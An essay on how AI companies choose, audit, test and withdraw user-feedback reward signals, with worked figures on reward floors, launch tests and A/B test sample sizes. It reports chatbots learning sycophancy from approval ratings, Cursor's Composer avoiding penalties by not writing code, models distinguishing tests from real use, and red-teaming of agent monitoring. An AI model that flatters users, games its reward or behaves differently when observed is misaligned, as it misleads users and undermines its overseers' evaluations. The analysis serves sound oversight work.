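AI developers have begun to give outsiders access without a court order. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though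 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Neither arrangement appears to require a review of feedback signals. People with access like METR's could probably find out which rewards a model was trained on, but they mainly look for models that deceive, escape control or misuse their abilities.

Outside researchers can investigate a company's training without examining its choice of feedback signals, as happened at OpenAI. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes three weeks of tests by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research. They discovered that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. The company has since started to monitor every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. But this monitoring is meant to catch agents that break rules. It could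 easily fail to flag a chatbot that learns to flatter users because flattery gets thumbs-ups, since the chatbot is doing what the reward encourages.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that might eventually cover user feedback signals. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), the companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

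In accounting, an internal control is a routine that stops one person from doing something important unchecked, such as the rule that a large payment needs two signatures. Requiring two signatures for a new reward would fit this definition. The standards haven't appeared yet, so nobody can say whether they will include a control like this, and a company designing its approval process now shouldn't assume that the auditors will look at it.

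### Records an outsider would need

Georgetown Law ended its brief on the GPT-4o update with questions for OpenAI that make a good list of missing records. It asked what internal research and messages showed about the company's knowledge of sycophancy, which reports by testers and researchers had documented it, and how the company responded. It also asked what OpenAI changed in its training data and model after the rollback, how it tested those changes, and whether it told users that the answers they had received might have validated doubts or encouraged impulsive decisions.

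An auditor examining feedback signals would need these records:

- every version of the signal register, including proposals that reviewers refused or teams withdrew
- the notice and consent wording in force when each batch of data came in, and a count of records by user's age group and country
- the full reward formula for each released model, with the weights and the spread of the scores
- the results of every trial run, along with the thresholds and the date on which someone set them
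- the candidates for each release and the usage figures that decision-makers saw
- reviewers' objections, the replies to them and the name of anyone who overruled a refusal
- complaints and internal reports about sycophancy after release

Documents prepared for an audit can make decisions look more orderly than they were. The auditor should therefore pick a few releases at random, trace each reward in the training code to an entry in the register, and interview the people who built the rewards. A reward with no entry is a clear failure, which the auditor can identify without judging what counts as flattery.

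Much of this material has to stay confidential, because the reward weights are valuable to competitors, and users who know the formula could manipulate it. The company could still publish a short statement with each model, listing the kinds of signal that influenced it, how those signals reached it, and the job title of the person who approved them. It should also include whether a reviewer objected. None of these facts would help a rival build a better model, and regulators could compare them with what the company tells its users.

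## Setting conditions, launching and withdrawing

Suppose the trial runs show that training on thumbs ratings reduces broken code but makes the model slightly more flattering. The approver can accept the signal with conditions instead of refusing it. These conditions can limit how the signal influences the model, and specify what the company must check at launch and when it must stop using the signal.

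### Conditions between yes and no

The simplest condition is a cap on the signal's weight in the reward. Anyone who can read the training code can check it, and it limits the damage if the signal is biased. But the same weight has a larger effect when the signal's scores vary more, so an approver could cap the effect instead, for example by letting the signal reverse the order of no more than 2 per cent of answer pairs. The team would have to remeasure that percentage each time it retrained the reward model.

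The approver can also require that the signal be used only for evaluation. A score stays informative for longer if nobody trains against it, and a company can use it to reject a candidate that users would dislike. Han and colleagues recommend using their reward model for hearts this way, but only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety, because it mainly captures a positive tone. The condition fails if a team keeps producing candidates until one gets a high score, so the approver should also limit how many it can produce.

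Training only on negative ratings may be safer than rewarding praise, but it can still teach a model to flatter. OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", and in Meta's data, users whose first-day share of thumbs-downs was ten percentage points higher had 7 per cent lower odds of retention. But users also mark down answers that disagree with them. If frank answers get a thumbs-down 6 per cent of the time and flattering ones 2 per cent, a model that learns only from thumbs-downs is penalised less for flattering. It may also learn to say as little as possible, much as Cursor's Composer avoided penalties by not writing code. Both problems shrink if a thumbs-down counts only after a check has confirmed a fault in the answer.

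The approver can also exclude feedback from minors or from emotional conversations, where ratings are least trustworthy. This requires a classifier, which will make mistakes. Han and colleagues tried using a lightweight safety classifier to filter out ratings that would teach the model unsafe behaviour, but it reduced the bias only marginally, and they kept the data. Even with a perfect filter, what the model learns from some conversations can change its behaviour in others. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a reward applied only to one optional ChatGPT personality also changed how the model wrote for everyone else. The team therefore has to test the excluded topics as carefully as the others.

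An expiry date forces the company to review the signal again, but expiry only stops further training on it. The released model keeps what it learned, and later models may learn the same habits from text it has written. The approval should specify what happens to existing models and data when it expires, because otherwise the team may let it lapse and keep using them.

### A floor instead of a weighted sum

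In a weighted sum, enough user approval can make up for any loss of helpfulness. A floor prevents this by ruling out answers below a minimum helpfulness score before approval is counted. Han and colleagues, who proposed a similar condition for heart reactions, expect a helpfulness reward model to accept a goodbye when the user is ready to leave, but not repeated goodbyes while the user is still talking.

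The business-plan example shows the difference. Answer A points out the cash-flow error bluntly, and Answer B flatters the user. Answer C, which is new, points out the error kindly. As before, the scores are invented, and helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | User approval | Sum, approval at 0.1 | Sum, approval at 0.3 | Approval, with a helpfulness floor of 0.75 |
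|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.2 |
| Answer B | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.82 | **1.00** | ruled out |
| Answer C | 0.78 | 0.9 | 0.5 | **0.87** | 0.97 | **0.5** |

With the sum, the kind, honest answer (C) scores highest at a weight of 0.1, but the flattering answer (B) overtakes it at about 0.22 and still leads at 0.3. With the floor, C wins at any weight because the floor excludes B before the answers are compared.

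A helpfulness floor set at the wrong level can do more harm than a sum that gives approval a low weight. If the approver sets the floor at 0.70, B qualifies and wins on approval, although a sum with an approval weight of 0.1 would have rejected it. A floor also gives the model no reason to be more helpful than the minimum, so an answer with a helpfulness of 0.95 and an approval of 0.45 would lose to C. It is therefore better to rule out answers below the floor and rank the rest by a sum that gives approval a low weight.

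Errors in the helpfulness score weaken the floor further. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, an answer like B, whose true helpfulness is 0.70, has a 16 per cent chance of scoring above 0.75. If the model writes four such answers to each prompt and the errors are independent, at least one will pass the floor for about half the prompts, and its high approval score then helps it win. Even more would pass if the helpfulness model overrates flattering answers, so specialists should check a sample of answers just above the floor.

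### What current launch tests measure

After training, the company decides whether to release the model. OpenAI publishes some of its launch tests in system cards, which are safety reports on individual models. Since October 2025 these have included a test of emotional reliance. A language model grades the tested model's answers, and the score is the share that comply with OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment.

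The table gives the scores for ChatGPT's Instant models, which answer without long reasoning. OpenAI based the November 2025 scores on difficult conversations with fixed earlier turns. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports scores from a newer test, in which a simulated user reacts to each answer and tries to draw the model into a violation.

| Model | Fixed conversations | Simulated users |
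|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | 68.8% | – |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | 98.6% | – |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 94.5% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | – | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | – | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | – | 96.3% |

GPT-5.1 Instant has a different score in each column, so the scores can't be compared across columns. Each column includes a model that OpenAI released and that did worse than the one before it. The failure rate rose from 1.4 to 5.5 per cent with GPT-5.1 Instant and from 0.5 to 3.7 per cent with GPT-5.5 Instant.

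OpenAI says the fall for GPT-5.5 Instant was not statistically significant. With 300 independent results per model, a gap of that size would have been significant, so the test was probably small or the results within each conversation were closely related. OpenAI also found no increase in undesirable answers in live experiments, and said it would investigate why the tests gave different results.

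Results can also differ between neighbouring topics, which an average would hide. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the flagship model, Sol, scored 99.1 per cent with simulated users on mental health, up from 82.0 for GPT-5.5, and 95.3 per cent on emotional reliance, up from 91.5. But it scored 85.6 per cent on self-harm, the lowest of the seven models compared.

OpenAI applies stricter limits on emotional reliance for users under 18. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of OpenAI's tests for this age group, including emotional reliance.

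These tests leave out most flattery. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that OpenAI's measures in this area record only whether the model violated a policy. Praising a bad business plan, for example, does not violate a policy on emotional dependence. Even on emotional dependence, an answer can comply with policy and still be poor. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 avoided violations in 68.8 per cent of the fixed conversations, but in a similar test it met OpenAI's fuller definition of good behaviour only 50 per cent of the time.

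Neither the GPT-5.5 Instant card nor the GPT-5.6 card has a section on sycophancy. OpenAI may test for it without publishing the results, but outsiders can't tell whether these models flatter people more than their predecessors did.

Anthropic reported in its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A company that tested only for flattery would have missed that increase. Anthropic also found that the model could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

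### When the figures look good and reviewers object

In April 2025, OpenAI had good figures and uneasy testers, and it trusted the figures. It has since promised to block launches on qualitative evidence, but a company also needs a procedure for doing so. The following rule is a proposal:

1. Any designated reviewer can stop a launch for five working days by describing a behaviour and attaching examples.
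2. During those five days, the team tests for that behaviour, against a pass mark that someone outside the team sets before seeing results.
3. If the model passes, the launch goes ahead. If it fails, the team has to fix it.
4. Thumbs ratings, win rates and return visits don't count as evidence against the objection.

When nobody can build a test in five days, reviewers can use a blind comparison to check a hunch that the new model is more flattering. They read 20 pairs of answers from the old and new models, without knowing which is which, and mark the more flattering answer in each. If they pick the new model in at least 15 pairs, the objection stands, because that would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.

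The drawback is delay, mostly to models with nothing wrong with them. Suppose a company plans to launch 20 models a year, two of which have a real problem. Reviewers object to 80 per cent of the bad models and 15 per cent of the good ones. The test then confirms 90 per cent of the objections to bad models and mistakenly confirms 5 per cent of the objections to good ones.

| Per year | Bad models | Good models |
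|---|---|---|
| Planned launches | 2 | 18 |
| Reviewers object | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| The test confirms the objection | 1.4 | 0.1 |

In this example, 63 per cent of objections are false alarms, which together take up about 14 working days a year. In return, the company stops 1.4 of its two bad launches. If every objection blocked a launch without a test, the company would lose 2.7 good models a year instead of 0.1.

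The share of objections that are false alarms depends heavily on how common bad launches are. If only one launch in 100 were bad, 95 per cent of objections would be false alarms, and managers might stop taking objections seriously. The company should therefore judge reviewers by whether they describe a testable behaviour, not by how often they are right.

Weak figures can also support one another. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 Instant, the model scored worse on emotional reliance than the October version of GPT-5, which users already had. Early live measurements also suggested a decline, though with low statistical confidence, so the launch may have made things worse for users. OpenAI notes in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that the model still did better than the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI reports that the next model, GPT-5.2, improved on both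 emotional reliance and mental health. A rule that compares each candidate with the current model would at least have delayed GPT-5.1 Instant for more tests.

### Why a small A/B test misses rare harm

The live measurements were inconclusive because the harm is rare. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many people showed signs of distress or attachment in ChatGPT:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
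|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The messages about suicide include implicit signs, which the share of users does not. Some people also appear in more than one row.

Suppose a new version of the model raises the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania by a fifth, from 0.07 to 0.084 per cent. With 500 million weekly users, the number ChatGPT had in April 2025, that would be 70,000 more people a week. The number of users an A/B test needs in each group is approximately

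n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] ÷ (p2 − p1)²

Here p1 and p2 are the two shares. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With p1 = 0.0007 and p2 = 0.00084, n is about 616,000.

| Rise from 0.07% to | Relative increase | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.077% | 10% | 2.35 million |
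| 0.084% | 20% | 616,000 |
| 0.105% | 50% | 112,000 |
| 0.14% | 100% | 34,000 |

With 10,000 users in each group, the company would expect 7 cases with the old model and 8.4 with the new one. The test would detect this rise only about 6 per cent of the time, compared with the 5 per cent of the time it would report a difference even if there were none. Finding no significant increase in a test of this size is therefore almost no evidence that the new model is safe.

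The formula also assumes that the company identifies every case correctly. OpenAI notes that a detector for something this rare cannot find a useful share of the real cases without producing some false positives. If a classifier found 80 per cent of the real cases and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of everyone else, nearly two thirds of the flagged users would be false positives. The test would then need about 2 million users in each group.

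Signs of distress can also rise without the model causing harm. Platformer points out that nearly a quarter of Americans have a mental illness in any year, and that the question is how much chatbots trigger or worsen these conditions. An approver should judge a signal mainly by how the model responds to people in distress, which is also easier to measure.

### Better ways to find rare harm

Targeted simulations create the rare situation on purpose. To detect a rise in bad answers from 5 to 8 per cent, a team needs about 1,060 simulated conversations per model, whereas a live test of rare signs needs hundreds of thousands of users. Simulated users may behave differently from real ones, so a good result may not carry over.

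Replaying real conversations reduces that risk. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's last answer from a past conversation and having the new model write another. The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations, all from users who allow their data to be used to improve models. For 20 kinds of bad behaviour, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were about tenfold. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* adds that when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast for GPT-5.4 got the direction right 92 per cent of the time.

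The method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in one message in 10,000, but if the model answers 2 per cent of those badly, only one message in 500,000 gets a bad answer. OpenAI also replays only a single answer, so it may miss flattery that builds up over a long conversation.

The team can get enough of these rare conversations by sampling ones that a classifier has already flagged. About 200 per model are enough to detect a rise in bad answers from 10 to 20 per cent. A live test would need about 280,000 users in each group to collect 200 conversations with signs of psychosis or mania. Replaying 200 old conversations requires no live users, so the team can test the new model without exposing vulnerable people to it. The sample still omits people whose distress the classifier can't recognise.

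Outsiders can do some of this forecasting without a company's logs. OpenAI repeated its forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Those forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used recent ChatGPT data.

None of these methods can measure how months of use affect people. For that, the company needs a long-running comparison group that uses a model trained without the signal but with every other change in the release. Because each new release requires another matched model, three or six months may be the longest the company can keep this up. It should run this comparison only for signals based on retention or emotion, and end it early if either group does clearly worse.

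### Tracing a habit to its reward

When users complain about a model's habit after launch, the company has to find the reward that caused it. For example, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 per cent more often and "gremlin" 52 per cent more often, mostly in metaphors. The increase seemed harmless, and OpenAI didn't find the cause until a larger rise with GPT-5.4 some months later.

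The first clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", a personality users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words, and checked which rewards gave higher scores to the answers that had them. The reward for the Nerdy personality did so in 76.2 per cent of the data sets. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to answers written under those instructions. OpenAI had also reused answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning,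 which strengthened the habit.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had that personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in its coding tool, Codex.

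OpenAI designed the goblin reward itself rather than deriving it from user feedback, but the same tracing method would work for a feedback signal. A team could collect pairs of frank and flattering answers to the same question and check which rewards score the flattering ones higher. Flattery would be harder to trace, because detecting undeserved praise takes a classifier, while a simple program can count the word "goblin". The goblin habit was conspicuous and still took months to explain, so a company shouldn't wait for an explanation before it withdraws a suspect signal.

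### Fixing the triggers in advance

After a launch, the people who approved a signal have a reason to interpret bad news generously. The approver should therefore write down beforehand which results will lead to withdrawal. These triggers are examples and would need adjusting to the product:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The released model flatters users at least 3 points more often than the matched model trained without the signal | Stop training on the signal and hold the next release |
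| Bad answers double in a monthly sample of 200 flagged conversations | Restore the earlier version within a day |
| The spread of the signal's scores grows by half | Set its weight to zero until the team has measured its effect again |
| Nobody can explain a new habit within four weeks | Suspend the signals whose rewards favour it |

Restoring an earlier version helps only if that version is better. GG, the version OpenAI restored in April 2025, was sycophantic too. Before each launch, the team should run the same tests on the fallback version as on the new one and practice switching to it. The matched model trained without the signal makes a good fallback because restoring it would keep the release's other improvements.

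Changing the system prompt is faster but covers less. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had regressed in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the claude.ai prompt had largely dealt with the problem. Companies that build products on these models write their own prompts, so they don't automatically get that protection.

To remove the signal from later training, the team has to set its weight to zero and also find the preference pairs and filters that used it, any reward model that learned from it, and the text that affected models wrote for later training. The team should also list every model already in training, because a model can inherit a habit after the reward has been removed, as GPT-5.5 did. The signal register makes this search possible if each entry lists the data and models that the signal has reached.

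### What users lose

Withdrawing a model can hurt people who rely on it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After strong protests, it restored the model for paying subscribers, some of whom had grown attached to its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Subscribers told OpenAI they needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

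OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, and that newer models offered a "Friendly" style and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Even if ChatGPT had only 500 million users, 0.1 per cent would be 500,000 people. The figure also understates demand if free users would have chosen GPT-4o too.

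TechRadar reported renewed anger at the decision. Some users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). These versions may lack ChatGPT's crisis hotlines or break reminders, so withdrawing a model can leave its most attached users with less protection.

These losses are a reason to withdraw early. HH was live for only a few days, which gave people little time to depend on it, while GPT-4o had been available for 15 months when OpenAI first removed it. A company that discovers a serious danger has to act at once, even if users protest. If a model poses no immediate danger and people have used it for months, the company can announce a removal date, let users try the replacement alongside the old model, and tell them how to export their work.

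The protests were also user feedback. OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI called more conversational, then scored worse on emotional reliance than the model it replaced. This doesn't prove that the feedback caused the drop, and GPT-5.2 did better. But the people who protest at losing a model are mostly those who liked it best, so a team should enter the protests in the signal register and survey users who said nothing before it changes the next model to satisfy the protesters.
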